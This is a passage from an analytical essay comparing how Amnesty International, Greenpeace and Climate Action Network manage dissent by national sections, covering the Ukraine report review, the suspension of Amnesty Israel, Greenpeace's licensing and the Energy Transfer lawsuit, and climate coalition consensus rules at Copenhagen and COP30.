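The review team interviewed 38 people and received 40 written submissions. It found that staff disagreed about who had authority to approve the release at each stage. The legal review began while colleagues were still commenting on the draft. Nobody kept a central record of objections, and several reviewers, including the Secretary General, did not know what earlier reviewers had objected to. One published sentence wrongly implied that satellite images confirmed the presence of Ukrainian troops, although Amnesty's own digital investigators had asked for it to be removed or moved.

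Amnesty International's coordination group for Ukraine never discussed the release's wider risks. Staff were somewhat reassured that Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office had recently published similar findings without a backlash. They also expected readers to remember Amnesty's long record of criticising Russia. National sections, which could have warned of risks involving Ukrainian refugees and diaspora communities in their countries, had almost no part in the process.

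The reviewers also described an informal hierarchy. The crisis team's reputation let it avoid working with others, and some staff had stopped objecting because they expected nobody to listen. This helps explain why the new offices made so little difference. The regional office discussed the release in early July and its managers commented on two drafts, so people outside the crisis team did have access, but no procedure required anyone to answer their concerns.

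The board mainly recommended showing drafts early to the offices most affected. Their advice could change the framing, timing and preparation of a publication but should not change its "evidence, analysis and claims". The board also recommended a log of serious objections that later approvers could see, and a way to raise disagreements outside the normal management chain. Limiting the offices' influence in this way is sensible up to a point, because a local office under pressure from its government should not be able to suppress a true finding. But an office may also be right about the facts, and would then have to rely on the log and the judgment of the people reading it.

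#### What the legal panel found

A separate panel of experts in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, examined whether the release was correct. The experts considered it entirely proper to criticise a country that is the victim of aggression. They found that the evidence reasonably supported the main factual claim, that Ukrainian forces had placed themselves near civilians who remained in those areas.

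The panel criticized Amnesty's legal conclusion that Ukrainian forces broke the law by failing to take every feasible precaution to protect civilians. It thought Amnesty could have said only that the forces might have broken the law, because Amnesty did not know enough about whether the army could have evacuated people. The panel also questioned the word "pattern" and recommended more contact with the Ukrainian authorities, who could have explained what alternatives their commanders had.

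The panel's findings suggest that Pokalchuk's request for a proper right of reply was about accuracy as well as diplomacy, though they do not support the view that Amnesty should have stayed silent. A longer exchange might have produced the missing information, or at least led to more cautious wording. Central control of research is supposed to protect every section from factual mistakes, but when the centre overstates a conclusion, every section has to defend it.

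### The suspension of Amnesty Israel

Amnesty's next major dispute concerned a section that publicly rejected a central finding. On 6 January 2025 the International Board suspended Amnesty Israel for two years. In its letter to the section's board, Amnesty International (2025) cited "endemic anti-Palestinian racism" within the section, as well as the section's hostility to Amnesty's positions and efforts to discredit Amnesty's research.

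On the second ground, the board complained that Amnesty Israel had tried to undermine two reports. In the first, published in 2022, Amnesty accused Israel of apartheid against Palestinians, and in the second, published in December 2024, it accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. The board objected especially to a press release and public briefing that the section had organised before the launch of the 2024 report without consulting the Secretariat.

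As evidence of racism, the board cited an internal investigation that reported in July 2024, its own warnings to the section in June 2022 and October 2024, and the resignations of several of the section's leaders. The Jerusalem Post quoted one of them, the section's chair Daniil Brodsky, as saying that other members had actively silenced Palestinian voices and humiliated a Palestinian board member at an assembly. It also reported his argument that the section had neither the legal experts nor the Palestinian input to judge the genocide report.

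Amnesty Israel denied discriminating against Palestinians. Ynet's *Amnesty International suspends Israel chapter over 'racism' allegations* reported that the section accepted Amnesty's conclusions about crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing but disputed its finding of genocide. The Jerusalem Post reported that the section believed only that such crimes were possible, and that a minority of its team thought there was enough evidence of genocide. A staff member told JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs, that Arab and Jewish colleagues contributed to the section's statements and reports. Anonymous insiders told the Jerusalem Post that Amnesty's leaders had prepared the racism allegation to justify the suspension, and that Amnesty was obsessed with Israel.

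The press accounts agree with the letter on the main points. The Jerusalem Post quoted a leaked email by the board's interim chair, Tiumalu Lauvale Peter Fa'afiu, and several of the quoted passages match the letter word for word. Others are worded differently, probably because the board also sent a message to the rest of the movement that day. The newspaper sometimes misdated the genocide report to 2023. The letter listed racism as the first ground for the suspension, whereas in JNS's *Amnesty International suspends Israeli branch for two years* an Amnesty spokesperson began with the section's failure to align itself with Amnesty's research.

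Two of the insiders' claims fit less well with the letter. One insider said that the section had not been notified and consulted in a way that allowed a meaningful appeal. The board had sent earlier warnings, and it gave the section 30 days to appeal, though only after the suspension had taken effect. Another insider thought that the suspension would have little practical effect because the section was largely autonomous. But the board withheld the section's first funding payment for 2025 until the two sides agreed how much the section needed for salaries and other contractual costs. JNS reported that, according to the Israeli finance minister's office, 80% of the section's budget came from Amnesty's headquarters. If that was right, withholding the payment could matter a great deal. The section was also under pressure from its own government, as the minister had ordered an inquiry into its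 tax benefits.

The racism charge is hard to judge from these accounts. It carries some weight because Brodsky and other former members made it under their own names, while most of the detailed denials came from anonymous sources, but this does not show how widespread the behaviour was. It is also unclear whether public disagreement alone would have led to a suspension, because the board relied on both grounds together.

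During the two-year suspension, which ends in January 2027, the section may not use Amnesty's name, logo or trademark, or take part in its international governance. Amnesty International promised a review committee to consider whether the section had a future in the movement. If the committee favoured reinstatement, the section would first have to carry out an agreed plan to address the board's concerns. Outlook India's *Why Is Amnesty International Facing Questions Over Its Impartiality?* (July 2026) still listed the suspension among the disputes damaging Amnesty's reputation. The committee's conclusions and the outcome of any appeal do not appear to be public.

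### Dissent before and after publication

The Secretariat employed its Ukrainian staff and could overrule them. They had no independent organisation from which to respond, so Pokalchuk's strongest option was to resign publicly. Amnesty Israel, however, was legally independent and could contradict the Secretariat on its own authority, so the board had to act through membership, funding and the right to use the name.

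Earlier access to drafts would probably have helped more in the Ukrainian case than in the Israeli one. Many of the Ukrainian objections were to framing, timing and the lack of a reply, and the board later said that local offices should be able to influence all three. Amnesty Israel disputed the legal conclusion itself, which the board's recommendation excludes from local offices' advice. Still, a source told The Jerusalem Post that sections had received only the executive summary of the genocide report before its release, and that this was unusual. If so, Amnesty gave the section most affected little chance to raise detailed objections privately, a year after its board had recommended early consultation. Amnesty may have feared a leak, and the section's decision to hold its own briefing before the launch shows that this fear had some basis.

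Amnesty does not punish every section that criticises it publicly. The Canadian section accused the Secretariat of poor legal analysis and of marginalising local expertise, yet it remained a member. Its complaint was mainly about how Amnesty had reached and presented a finding, and the movement had already promised an independent review. Amnesty Israel's criticism was harder to accommodate because the section rejected the conclusions of two major reports in three years, and other sections were campaigning on those conclusions.

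Sections can also disagree by doing little to promote a campaign. In July 2023, +972 Magazine reported that the German section had largely avoided promoting Amnesty's campaign against Israeli apartheid on social media and at public events. This weakened the campaign in an important country, but it gave opponents no conflicting statement to quote. Amnesty's system is much better at stopping sections from contradicting a finding than at getting them to campaign on it.

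## How does Greenpeace control its name while national offices choose their campaigns?

Greenpeace tightly controls who may use its name but lets its national and regional organisations run most of its campaigns. Amnesty concentrates its control on research findings instead. The difference goes back to the 1970s, when any group of activists could call itself Greenpeace and one such group eventually sued another.

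### The dispute over the name

Greenpeace began in Vancouver as a committee opposed to American nuclear tests in Alaska. In 1971 its members sailed towards the test site in a fishing boat they had renamed Greenpeace, and admirers elsewhere soon adopted the name. By the late 1970s about 15 to 20 groups in several countries were using it, with no shared accounts or rules.

The Vancouver group considered itself the headquarters but was deep in debt, while the San Francisco office was raising much more money. Vancouver wanted authority over the American offices, but they refused. In 1979 Vancouver sued San Francisco over the right to the Greenpeace name. A long case would have used up donations on both sides and could have left the winner with a discredited name.

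David McTaggart, a Canadian who had sailed into the French nuclear test zone in the Pacific and later built up the European groups, persuaded them to settle. The Europeans helped pay Vancouver's debts, and Vancouver gave up its claim to run the movement. In October 1979 the groups set up Greenpeace International. Each group would contribute a share of its income and have one vote.

A few groups stayed outside the new organisation. One of them, London Greenpeace, was a small anarchist group with no connection to it, and kept its name for another two decades. In the 1990s McDonald's sued two London Greenpeace activists for libel over a leaflet. The trial was one of the longest in English history, and newspaper readers could easily have mistaken the two for members of the larger organisation.

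### Licences and votes

According to Greenpeace International's *How we're structured*, 25 national and regional organisations work in more than 50 countries. Each consists of one or more legal entities and has its own board. Greenpeace International, a Dutch foundation based in Amsterdam, licenses them to use the Greenpeace name within their own territories.

Greenpeace International's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), which applied until the end of 2025, required an organisation using the name to follow common principles and policies, send Greenpeace International monthly financial reports and devote at least 80% of its campaign resources to projects that contributed to a Global Programme. The organisation's board could appoint an executive director only with the agreement of the International Executive Director, who runs Greenpeace International. The international board could expel an organisation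 by a four-fifths vote and withdraw its right to the name. Greenpeace International's *Articles of Association* (2019) also required national policy declarations to agree with the international body's.

These rules left some room for disagreement. For instance, a national organisation's own governing bodies had the final say on how it contributed to the Global Programme, so the 80% requirement was less strict than it appears. Greenpeace International (2026) maintains that it "does not exercise control" over the national organisations. This fairly describes their legal independence, but an office cannot freely ignore Greenpeace International when it needs a licence and an agreed choice of director.

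Each national board appoints a trustee, and the trustees meet as the Council at an annual general meeting. Under the 2022 rules, every organisation with voting status had one vote. Newer organisations could join discussions but could not vote until they met requirements for management, finance and public support. Ordinary motions needed a simple majority, spending and changes to the rules needed two-thirds, and changes to the Articles of Association needed four-fifths. Trustees had to consider the interests of Greenpeace as a whole and could not take binding instructions from the organisation that appointed them.

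Most Greenpeace donors have no vote in its governance. Greenpeace Nordic (2026), for example, limits its voting membership to 20 people and excludes its staff and directors. If it has fewer than six members, its board or Greenpeace International may appoint more. Greenpeace supporters therefore have much less formal influence than Amnesty members.

The international board, not the trustees, decided on the Long Term Global Framework and any new campaign area. The International Executive Director recommended the framework to the board after consulting the national directors. The trustees had indirect power because they elected the board and could remove its members by a two-thirds vote. Wong recommends a similar arrangement, in which the center approves the agenda and national offices carry it out, although Greenpeace's national directors could also regularly propose ideas.

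Greenpeace changed the system on 1 January 2026. According to Greenpeace International's *How we're governed*, a Supervisory Board now oversees the International Executive Director and consults the trustees on changes to the model licence, the budget ceiling and the formula for contributions, all of which previously needed the trustees' approval. The trustees no longer elect the board directly, since a committee of trustees and board members now makes binding nominations, but they can still remove it. The trustees, who represent the organisations that lost formal power to the centre, agreed to the reform at their 2025 meeting.

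### Who pays for the centre

National organisations pay Greenpeace International a percentage of their income, and it passes part of the money to newer or poorer ones. Greenpeace International's *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records contributions of €109.7 million, about 94% of its income that year, and grants of €34.5 million to national and regional organisations.

| Organisation | Paid to Greenpeace International in 2025 (€ million) | Received from it (€ million) |
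|---|---|---|
| Germany | 35.9 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| France | 9.6 | 0 |
| United States | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| East Asia | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 0 | 6.6 |
| Southeast Asia | 0 | 6.4 |
| All organisations | 109.7 | 34.5 |

Germany, the United Kingdom and France together paid more than half of the total. Equal voting prevents them from buying decisions directly, but their money probably gives them influence in other ways. Greenpeace International would lose a third of its contributions if its board expelled Greenpeace Germany, which has also lent it €10 million towards a new ship. The threat of losing the licence is therefore far more credible against an office that depends on grants than against one that funds them.

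Greenpeace International can also influence campaigns more gently through grants. In 2025 it awarded €6.2 million for locally run campaigns that served global priorities. An office could still work on something else, but it would have to find the money itself.

### Moving campaigns to national offices

In the early 2010s, Greenpeace moved much of its campaign leadership from Amsterdam to national organisations, at about the time Amnesty was moving researchers out of London. Greenpeace International calls the present arrangement "tight-loose-tight". It closely coordinates the overall strategy, leaves national organisations to develop and run campaign projects, alone or in groups, and then coordinates the evaluations. In 2025 it had an average of 136 staff in Amsterdam and 241 based in national and regional organisations, not counting ships' crews.

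Because of this division of labour, the Global Programme may not get enough resources, a risk that Greenpeace International rates in its 2025 report as high in impact and medium in likelihood. National organisations can approve a global project and then assign their best people to something else, much as Amnesty's German section could leave a campaign largely unpromoted. Greenpeace International wants offices to share the staff who coordinate global projects.

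The other risk is that organisations will disagree about values. Greenpeace evaluated its response to what it calls "recent Israel-Palestine events" and is using the lessons to develop a peace policy. Its environmental programme presumably gave offices little guidance on what to say about a war. Greenpeace is also working on a set of core values to address differences between organisations. Greenpeace International considers serious disagreement of this sort unlikely, though Amnesty's experience with its Israeli section suggests how damaging it can be.

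### When help from other offices works

The annual report does not show whether national offices win more often when they campaign alone, and the best evidence on that question predates the reform. *The geographic scope of environmental problems and the impact of internal support* (Plourde, 2022) examined 102 protests and direct actions that Greenpeace organisations in Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom carried out in 1999 and 2000. Plourde took the data from a confidential inventory commissioned by Greenpeace's board and checked it against 22 interviews with campaigners.

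Three people with no connection to Greenpeace judged whether each action had succeeded. They found that 22 had clearly changed a company's practices or public policy, and judged the other 80 by whether they had achieved their stated objective. Plourde then compared actions helped by Greenpeace International or another national organisation with those that had no such help. He allowed for differences in money, experience, public support, the number of activists and the type of target.

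On average, actions with help had a 14% higher probability of success. Actions on problems that crossed the country's borders usually did better with help, but those on problems within one country usually did better without it. A German campaigner gave an example from Bavaria, where local people treated Greenpeace's team as strangers. The team's forest expert had a Hamburg accent and did not know the mayor.

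Greenpeace International could also attach conditions to its help. Greenpeace Netherlands once asked for support in a campaign about a threatened ecosystem on the border of Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Two other national organisations refused because the campaign did not fit their priorities. Greenpeace International was willing to help but wanted to talk about climate change instead of gas extraction. The Dutch campaigners thought the public would not understand the climate message. In the end, they protested against gas extraction while Greenpeace International held a climate exhibition on its ship, the Rainbow Warrior.

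Plourde's general conclusion is plausible, but his figures are less reliable than they look. He estimates a coefficient of 6.69 for local actions without help, using a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Taken literally, an effect that large could turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. It probably means that the data included few such actions and nearly all of them succeeded. Offices might also have helped mainly with actions they expected to win. Plourde checked for this in internal correspondence and interviews, and found that requests for support depended mostly on available resources and the need to keep activists motivated.

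All five organisations were also in rich, neighbouring democracies fairly open to protest. Plourde warns that help from Europe might be less welcome in countries of the global South, even on an international problem. His study is therefore a poor guide to countries where the authorities distrust foreign organisations.

### Greenpeace in mainland China

Greenpeace is best known for nonviolent direct action, in which activists board a ship or block a gate, accept the risk of arrest and hope that pictures of the confrontation reach the news. In August 1995 its activists tried this in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, where they unfolded a banner against Chinese nuclear tests. The police detained them and expelled them from the country.

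Greenpeace opened an office in Hong Kong two years later and then began building a permanent presence in Beijing. In mainland China, its staff gave up the law-breaking confrontations that Greenpeace used elsewhere. They relied mainly on field investigations, laboratory tests, work with journalists, and discussions with companies and officials. They still organised some symbolic displays, such as placing 100 melting ice sculptures of children in a Beijing park in 2009 to draw attention to shrinking glaciers.

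The office kept several of Greenpeace's environmental goals and continued to criticise powerful companies by name. In 2004 it accused Asia Pulp & Paper of illegal logging in Yunnan province. A hotel association in another province then urged its members to stop buying the company's paper. The company sued the association but later dropped the case. In 2013 Greenpeace accused Shenhua, a huge state-owned coal company, of draining groundwater for a plant in Inner Mongolia. Shenhua agreed in 2014 to stop using groundwater at the plant.

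Unlike the 1995 protest, these campaigns shared the central government's aim of reducing pollution and illegal logging, so Greenpeace could present evidence that companies were breaking existing rules or undermining official policy. The Beijing office seems less likely to campaign against Chinese nuclear weapons, although Greenpeace's mission still includes global disarmament. Outsiders can see which tactics the office gave up more easily than which subjects it decided to avoid, so some of what looks like a change in tactics may have been a drift in goals.

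Greenpeace's rules allow this kind of adjustment. Greenpeace International's annual report for 2021 describes global policies that national organisations adopt according to local realities and needs. But adapting to local conditions does not guarantee that an office can keep operating. Since 2017, China has required foreign NGOs to register with the police and find an official sponsor. India cancelled Greenpeace India's permission to receive money from abroad, and Plourde reports that Greenpeace in China was in a similar position.

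### The Nazca Lines

Greenpeace's caution in China protected its local staff, but its activists in Peru showed the risk of acting without such local knowledge. The Nazca Lines are enormous figures in the desert of southern Peru. People made them well over a thousand years ago by removing dark stones to expose paler ground. In December 2014, during UN climate talks in Lima, Greenpeace activists from several countries entered a prohibited area beside a figure of a hummingbird. They laid out large yellow cloth letters calling for renewable energy and photographed them from the air.

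The activists left footprints in the fragile ground around the hummingbird, though they did not walk on the hummingbird itself. Peruvians were furious, and the government sought to prosecute those responsible. Greenpeace first said the team had taken care to avoid damage, then apologised. Kumi Naidoo, then International Executive Director, travelled to Lima to apologise in person.

The message was orthodox, since every Greenpeace organisation supported renewable energy. The mistake was in the tactics, which Greenpeace leaves largely to its campaigners. Greenpeace had no national office in Peru to object to the plan or live with the consequences. A Peruvian campaigner would almost certainly have known what the site meant to the public.

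The licence could not prevent this, because the activists were entitled to use the name. It also mattered little to the public which Greenpeace organisation had planned the action. Plourde found that German news coverage of Greenpeace mentioned no organisers or activists from outside the country, and the public saw only "Greenpeace". Greenpeace International now has standards for assessing risk, approving actions and taking responsibility for them afterwards. Such checks work best if someone who knows the country takes part.

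### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

A lawsuit in North Dakota has tested whether keeping Greenpeace's organisations legally separate can protect their money better than their reputation. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people protested near the Standing Rock reservation against the Dakota Access Pipeline, which Energy Transfer was building. Energy Transfer later sued Greenpeace International and two American organisations, Greenpeace USA and Greenpeace Fund. Greenpeace considers the case a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence critics by burdening them with legal costs.

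The trial ran from 24 February to 19 March 2025. The Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace Trial Monitoring Committee, a group of lawyers who observed it, put Energy Transfer's claim at $300 million. The jury awarded about $667 million, finding that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and defamed it. In *Greenpeace to appeal after North Dakota court denies new trial request* (2026), Greenpeace USA accuses the company of trying to erase Indigenous people's leadership of the protests.

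In October 2025 Judge James Gion cut the award to $345 million, and in early 2026 he entered judgment for that amount. Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing that the jurors were biased and the jury instructions contained errors. According to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026), Gion refused on 2 November 2026. He noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and left the alleged legal errors to the appeal. Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court, so the final amount is still uncertain.

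#### What legal separation protected

Energy Transfer did not sue the other 24 national and regional organisations, so the judgment is not against them. Greenpeace Germany, for instance, can still raise and spend its own money. If Greenpeace were a single worldwide body, its assets in every country would be at risk.

Because the organizations were separate, the jury could also assign a different amount to each defendant. It ordered Greenpeace USA to pay about $404 million of the original award, and the other two about $131 million each. But Greenpeace International still owed a very large sum for its part in a dispute on another continent, though it argued that its only relevant act had been to sign an open letter along with hundreds of other groups. The campaigning and fundraising bodies in the United States were separate too, but both were still defendants in the case.

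Greenpeace International's accounts show net assets of €82.3 million at the end of 2025, of which about €40.5 million was freely available. It had set nothing aside for the judgment because it thought it could not reliably estimate the cost. It planned to reserve €10 million to support efforts across the network if needed, and it may choose to help national organisations with legal expenses. Organisations that the judgment does not name could therefore end up paying for it through their contributions.

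As a Dutch foundation, Greenpeace International could also respond in the Netherlands, where it sued Energy Transfer in 2025, accusing the company of abusing the American legal system. *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported progress in that case in June. But in August, after a decision by the state supreme court, Gion restricted what Greenpeace International could argue in the Dutch case. He ordered it to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota lawsuit had no legal foundation and barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict.

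The founders of Greenpeace International gave the name to a central body so that national groups would stop fighting over it. That body also runs the ships and distributes money to poorer offices. If it lost most of its assets in an American lawsuit, national organisations would keep their own funds and staff but could lose much of what connects them.

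## How do independent climate groups agree on common positions?

Greenpeace's offices share a name that the central organisation can withdraw from any of them. Much international climate campaigning depends instead on coalitions whose members keep their own names, donors and reputations. In *Networks in Contention* (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Hadden quotes an official at the conservation group WWF as saying in 2008 that the main climate groups worked together "quite a lot" but were careful not to appear to do so all the time, because each was a separate brand.

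The largest of these coalitions is Climate Action Network (CAN). It began in the 1980s with a regional network in Europe and national networks in the United States and Britain. In a history of those years published by Climate Action Network (2021), the Greenpeace campaigner Steve Sawyer recalled that members trusted recognised experts to act and then backed them. By 2009 CAN linked 700 NGOs in more than 90 countries, and it now has over 2,000 members. Few of them can know the experts personally, so the network relies on written rules.

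### How Climate Action Network adopts a position

Most members join through a node, an association of member organisations in one country or region. Under Climate Action Network's *CAN Charter* (2021), a new node needs at least three proposed members and the approval of the General Assembly, the network's highest body. Each node has its own governing body, makes its own rules and is responsible for campaigning in its territory. For example, the node for Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia excludes organisations affiliated with fossil fuel businesses or any government. Its charter (CAN EECCA, 2025) also allows it to admit individual activists who have no registered organisation, presumably because registering one is difficult in parts of the region.

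International positions usually start in working groups that follow the themes of the UN climate talks. Interested members and nodes draft a text with help from the international secretariat. They must then reach consensus, which under the charter means that "only a small minority disagrees". The working group's coordinators and the secretariat judge whether the minority is small enough. An organisation that took part in the drafting and still objects can ask for a footnote recording its disagreement. But if a node formally disagrees, CAN cannot adopt the statement.

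In the Climate Action Network (CAN), a national network, or node, can veto a proposed position, but a single charity can be overruled. Once CAN has adopted a position, members and nodes may still publish their own statements, but these should not contradict it. Under the charter, "publicly and actively undermining CAN positions" is a serious breach that can lead to expulsion. The General Assembly can also suspend a node's use of the CAN name.

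CAN thus keeps its procedure and the resulting positions constant. Members can stay silent about a position they dislike, much as Amnesty's German section did. They can also use the footnote to dissent on the record without issuing a rival statement, an option that might have been useful in Amnesty's disputes.

### One demand on its way to a UN conference

CAN's campaign for a "just transition mechanism" shows how groups bring a shared demand to a COP, the annual UN climate conference. The idea of a just transition came from the labour movement, which wanted to protect workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels during the shift away from them. Governments set up a programme of discussions in 2022, but campaigners wanted a permanent body that could also give countries practical support.

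CAN's members held their annual strategy meeting in Rio de Janeiro in February 2025, where they heard from the Brazilian diplomat who would preside over COP30 that November. Campaigners then circulated the proposal at regional meetings in Latin America, according to *Just Transition Negotiations at COP30* by GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation that supported the mechanism. GI-ESCR reports that by the preparatory talks in Bonn in June, the proposal had become one of the campaigners' main demands and a few governments had begun to support it. The draft from Bonn kept the mechanism as one option, alongside improving the existing programme or postponing a decision.

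In October CAN and the Women and Gender Constituency, one of the official observer groupings at the talks, wrote a paper explaining how the body could work. Climate Action Network's *The Belem Action Mechanism for a Global Just Transition* (2025) presents its plan as an elaboration of a proposal from several constituencies, so the demand no longer belonged to CAN alone. There appears to be no public record of how CAN's own members approved it, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected or came close to using a veto.

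At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, backed the mechanism. The European Union, Britain, Norway, Australia, Canada and Japan preferred to strengthen existing bodies, and the EU proposed an action plan instead. Governments agreed to "develop" a mechanism, though campaigners had wanted them to "establish" one. GI-ESCR considers the wording important because it left the mechanism's structure, governance and resources to later negotiations.

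*COP30 secures breakthrough on a 'Just Transition Mechanism'* (Kung, 2025) attributes the breakthrough to the unity of the developing countries, the Brazilian presidency and persistent pressure from NGOs. That is probably fair, but most accounts of the negotiations come from groups that campaigned for the mechanism. Their influence is hard to separate from that of a bloc of more than 100 governments that had its own reasons to want support.

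The demand then became more detailed. Climate Action Network's *Views on the process for operationalisation of a Just Transition Mechanism* (2026), submitted in March, asked for a committee that would meet at least quarterly, a technical body with regional representation, a dedicated budget and a first meeting in April 2027. More than 700 organisations from 88 countries joined an appeal for the mechanism that November. But the outcome of COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, was "fairly limited or procedural", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). *Climate negotiations lose purpose as COP31 ran into over time in Antalya* (Robillard, 2026), a press release from the network's Canadian node, reported that governments had put off starting the mechanism until COP32 in Addis Ababa.

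The Canadian node blamed a group of countries that included Canada, but praised Canada as one of the few to bring new climate finance to the conference. A foreign secretariat could have made the same criticism, but the Canadian node is better placed to repeat it to ministers and journalists at home. This is a good example of local work on a common demand, although the demand has not yet been met.

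### The rival network and the Copenhagen summit

CAN's rules bind only organisations that join it. In December 2007, at the UN talks in Bali, a group of social movements and NGOs set up a separate coalition, Climate Justice Now! Its *Founding Statement* (2007) condemned "false solutions" to climate change, including carbon offsets, the trading of carbon stored in forests, and fuels made from crops. It also accused rich countries of pressing poorer ones to cut emissions while neglecting their own obligations, and promised to take the coalition's struggle into the streets as well as the talks.

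The new coalition had a fixed set of principles and much less procedure than CAN. A year after Bali, its founders agreed on what Carbon Trade Watch's *Climate Justice Now! statement* (2008) calls "a very short statement of unity", and any organisation that supported it could join the mailing list. Members therefore knew what they all opposed, but they had no equivalent of CAN's detailed process for agreeing what to ask of negotiators.

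This was only partly a split in the climate movement, though people often describe it as one. Hadden emphasises the arrival of new groups as climate change became more prominent, including development charities and veterans of protests against the World Trade Organization. Many of these newcomers had never worked closely with CAN. As the number of organisations grew, the connections between them became sparser and two coalitions formed, with few members in common.

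The Climate Action Network (CAN) and Climate Justice Now! both went to Copenhagen in December 2009, when governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. Groups on CAN's side based their demands on climate science, with slogans such as "Keep Global Warming Below 2 Degrees!", and lobbied delegates inside the conference. Climate Justice Now! and its allies blamed the economic system for climate change and prepared direct action.

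Nearly 100,000 people joined the main march. About 2,000 fell behind, many in a separate bloc dressed in black, and a few smashed windows. Police arrested more than 700 people that morning. Some groups had also threatened to take over the talks. The UN secretariat responded by excluding almost all observers from the last three days, so CAN's lobbyists lost their access along with the protesters. The negotiations ended in a non-binding accord far short of what either coalition wanted.

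### Why some groups lobbied and others protested

Hadden asked why some organisations chose protest while others in the same political situation continued to lobby. Earlier scholars had mainly argued that groups protest when they lack access to decision-makers, or that an organisation's age, wealth and ideology shape its tactics. But some groups in her study protested when they had plenty of access, and others changed tactics although little else about them had changed.

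She proposed that groups copy the organisations they work with, because partners share information about planned actions, pool money and people, and persuade one another that a tactic is legitimate. To test this, she mapped the ties between organisations and combined statistical analysis with interviews, a study of their published language and many hours of observation. Busby (2015), in *The fracturing of the climate network*, reports her central statistical result that groups with more ties in 2008 to organisations that had used contentious tactics were more likely to use such tactics themselves in 2009. She largely ruled out the possibility that these groups were just responding to protests they had seen in the media.

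*The Power of Peers*, an article Hadden wrote with Lorien Jasny, addresses the same question with a network autocorrelation model. In simplified form, a model of this kind estimates:

tendency to protest = ρ × (protest by connected groups) + (effect of the group's own characteristics) + chance

If ρ is above zero, a group is more likely to protest when the groups connected to it have done so, even after allowing for its own characteristics. Researchers can then test different definitions of a connection. *The Power of Peers* finds an effect among organisations with direct ties to each other, but not among those that merely occupy similar positions in the network, which suggests that contact matters more than imitation of distant rivals.

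One weakness of this evidence is that a group already considering protest may look for partners with experience of it, so its ties may partly result from its plans. Measuring ties a year before the protests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and Hadden accepts that tactics also reshaped the network. Busby objects that Hadden's measure of contentious action includes both an orderly march with a permit and an attempt to occupy the conference, although many CAN members were comfortable with the march. He doubts that separating the two would change the findings much.

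If Hadden is right, a chapter can drift from its movement without intending to. In the earlier example, the jobs chapter would pick up the tactics and vocabulary of trade unions, and the audit chapter those of committee staff, unless the two also worked together. Regular joint projects may do as much to keep their message consistent as a rule against contradicting each other.

### Friends of the Earth International

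Friends of the Earth International had ties to both coalitions. It was an early member of Climate Justice Now!, while national Friends of the Earth groups belonged to CAN. According to Busby, organisations in this position were unwilling or unable to act as brokers between the two sides.

The federation's structure makes this kind of double membership easy. It generally has one member group per country, and each group votes at the general meeting, raises its own money and chooses its own campaigns. Unlike Greenpeace's offices, the groups do not have to share a name. The German member is called BUND and the Dutch one Milieudefensie.

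National autonomy has sometimes produced campaigns that groups in other countries wanted to copy. In 2005 Friends of the Earth in Britain started the Big Ask, a campaign for a law requiring steady cuts in emissions. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, and Friends of the Earth groups elsewhere in Europe began similar campaigns aimed at their own governments. The demand spread because it had worked in Britain, and no central office had to impose it.

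Autonomy was less helpful when members disagreed about the federation itself. Southern groups, many of which worked with communities resisting mines, dams or oil companies, objected to the influence of richer northern groups that focused more on lobbying. The Ecuadorian group Acción Ecológica left in the early 2000s. The remaining members spent several years negotiating a common vision and strategy, which gave them shared principles but left national demands to each group. A government can therefore predict Friends of the Earth's general outlook more easily than its local member's demands.

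### Does consensus produce weak demands?

Critics of consensus argue that it reduces a coalition to the lowest common demand, since the most cautious member can refuse anything stronger. The argument depends heavily on who has a veto. Suppose demands range in strength from 0 to 10, and five members will accept demands no stronger than 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Under strict unanimity, they can agree on 3 at most. If the coordinators may treat one dissenter as a small minority, the members can agree on 7. But if that dissenter is a CAN node and formally objects, the limit returns to 3.

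The just transition campaign is evidence against the simple version of the criticism. CAN's proposal was specific, became more so over time and went further than rich countries would accept. The weaker wording came from the governments' negotiations. CAN has also kept a firm position on nuclear power, which divides environmentalists. Its charter commits it to a nuclear-free future. It could do this partly because organisations that strongly favour nuclear power have little reason to join, and consensus is much easier after a network has selected its members.

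A new UN body was probably easy to agree on because it required little of the member organisations and each constituency could ask for a place in it. Carbon trading was harder to agree on, and the critics who met in Bali formed a separate coalition. Consensus may do more to keep divisive subjects off the agenda than to weaken the demands that remain, but one successful campaign is too little evidence to judge how often that happens.

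### Did the division harm the climate cause?

The clearest harm at Copenhagen was that NGOs lost access. Busby also reports that restrictions on civil society continued at later meetings, and agrees with Hadden that the divided movement was less able to speak with one voice. But governments also exclude NGOs for reasons other than protest. CAN's Canadian node complained of exclusion at COP31 too, and blamed the presidency's private diplomacy in the final days.

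The division is much less likely to have prevented a treaty. Months before the summit, the financial crisis and the situation in Washington had made a binding agreement improbable. Any treaty would also have needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate. Busby thinks a united movement would not have stopped governments from turning to voluntary national pledges, and he considers that change an improvement because it allowed the United States and China to take part.

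Defenders of separate coalitions reply that each can do a different job. Sociologists describe a "radical flank effect", in which radicals make moderates seem more reasonable to officials, although radicals can also provoke a crackdown on everyone. Copenhagen offers some evidence of both effects. Climate Justice Now! persuaded only a few governments, such as those of Bolivia and Venezuela, to use its language at the time. But moderate campaigners took up climate justice in later negotiations, and CAN's 2021 charter includes it in the opening description of the network. The outsiders may have influenced other campaigners more than governments.

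Such a division of labour works only if officials can tell the coalitions apart and are willing to treat them differently. The two networks in Copenhagen had different names, slogans and marches, but the UN secretariat still excluded both.

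## What happens when anyone can start a chapter of a climate movement?

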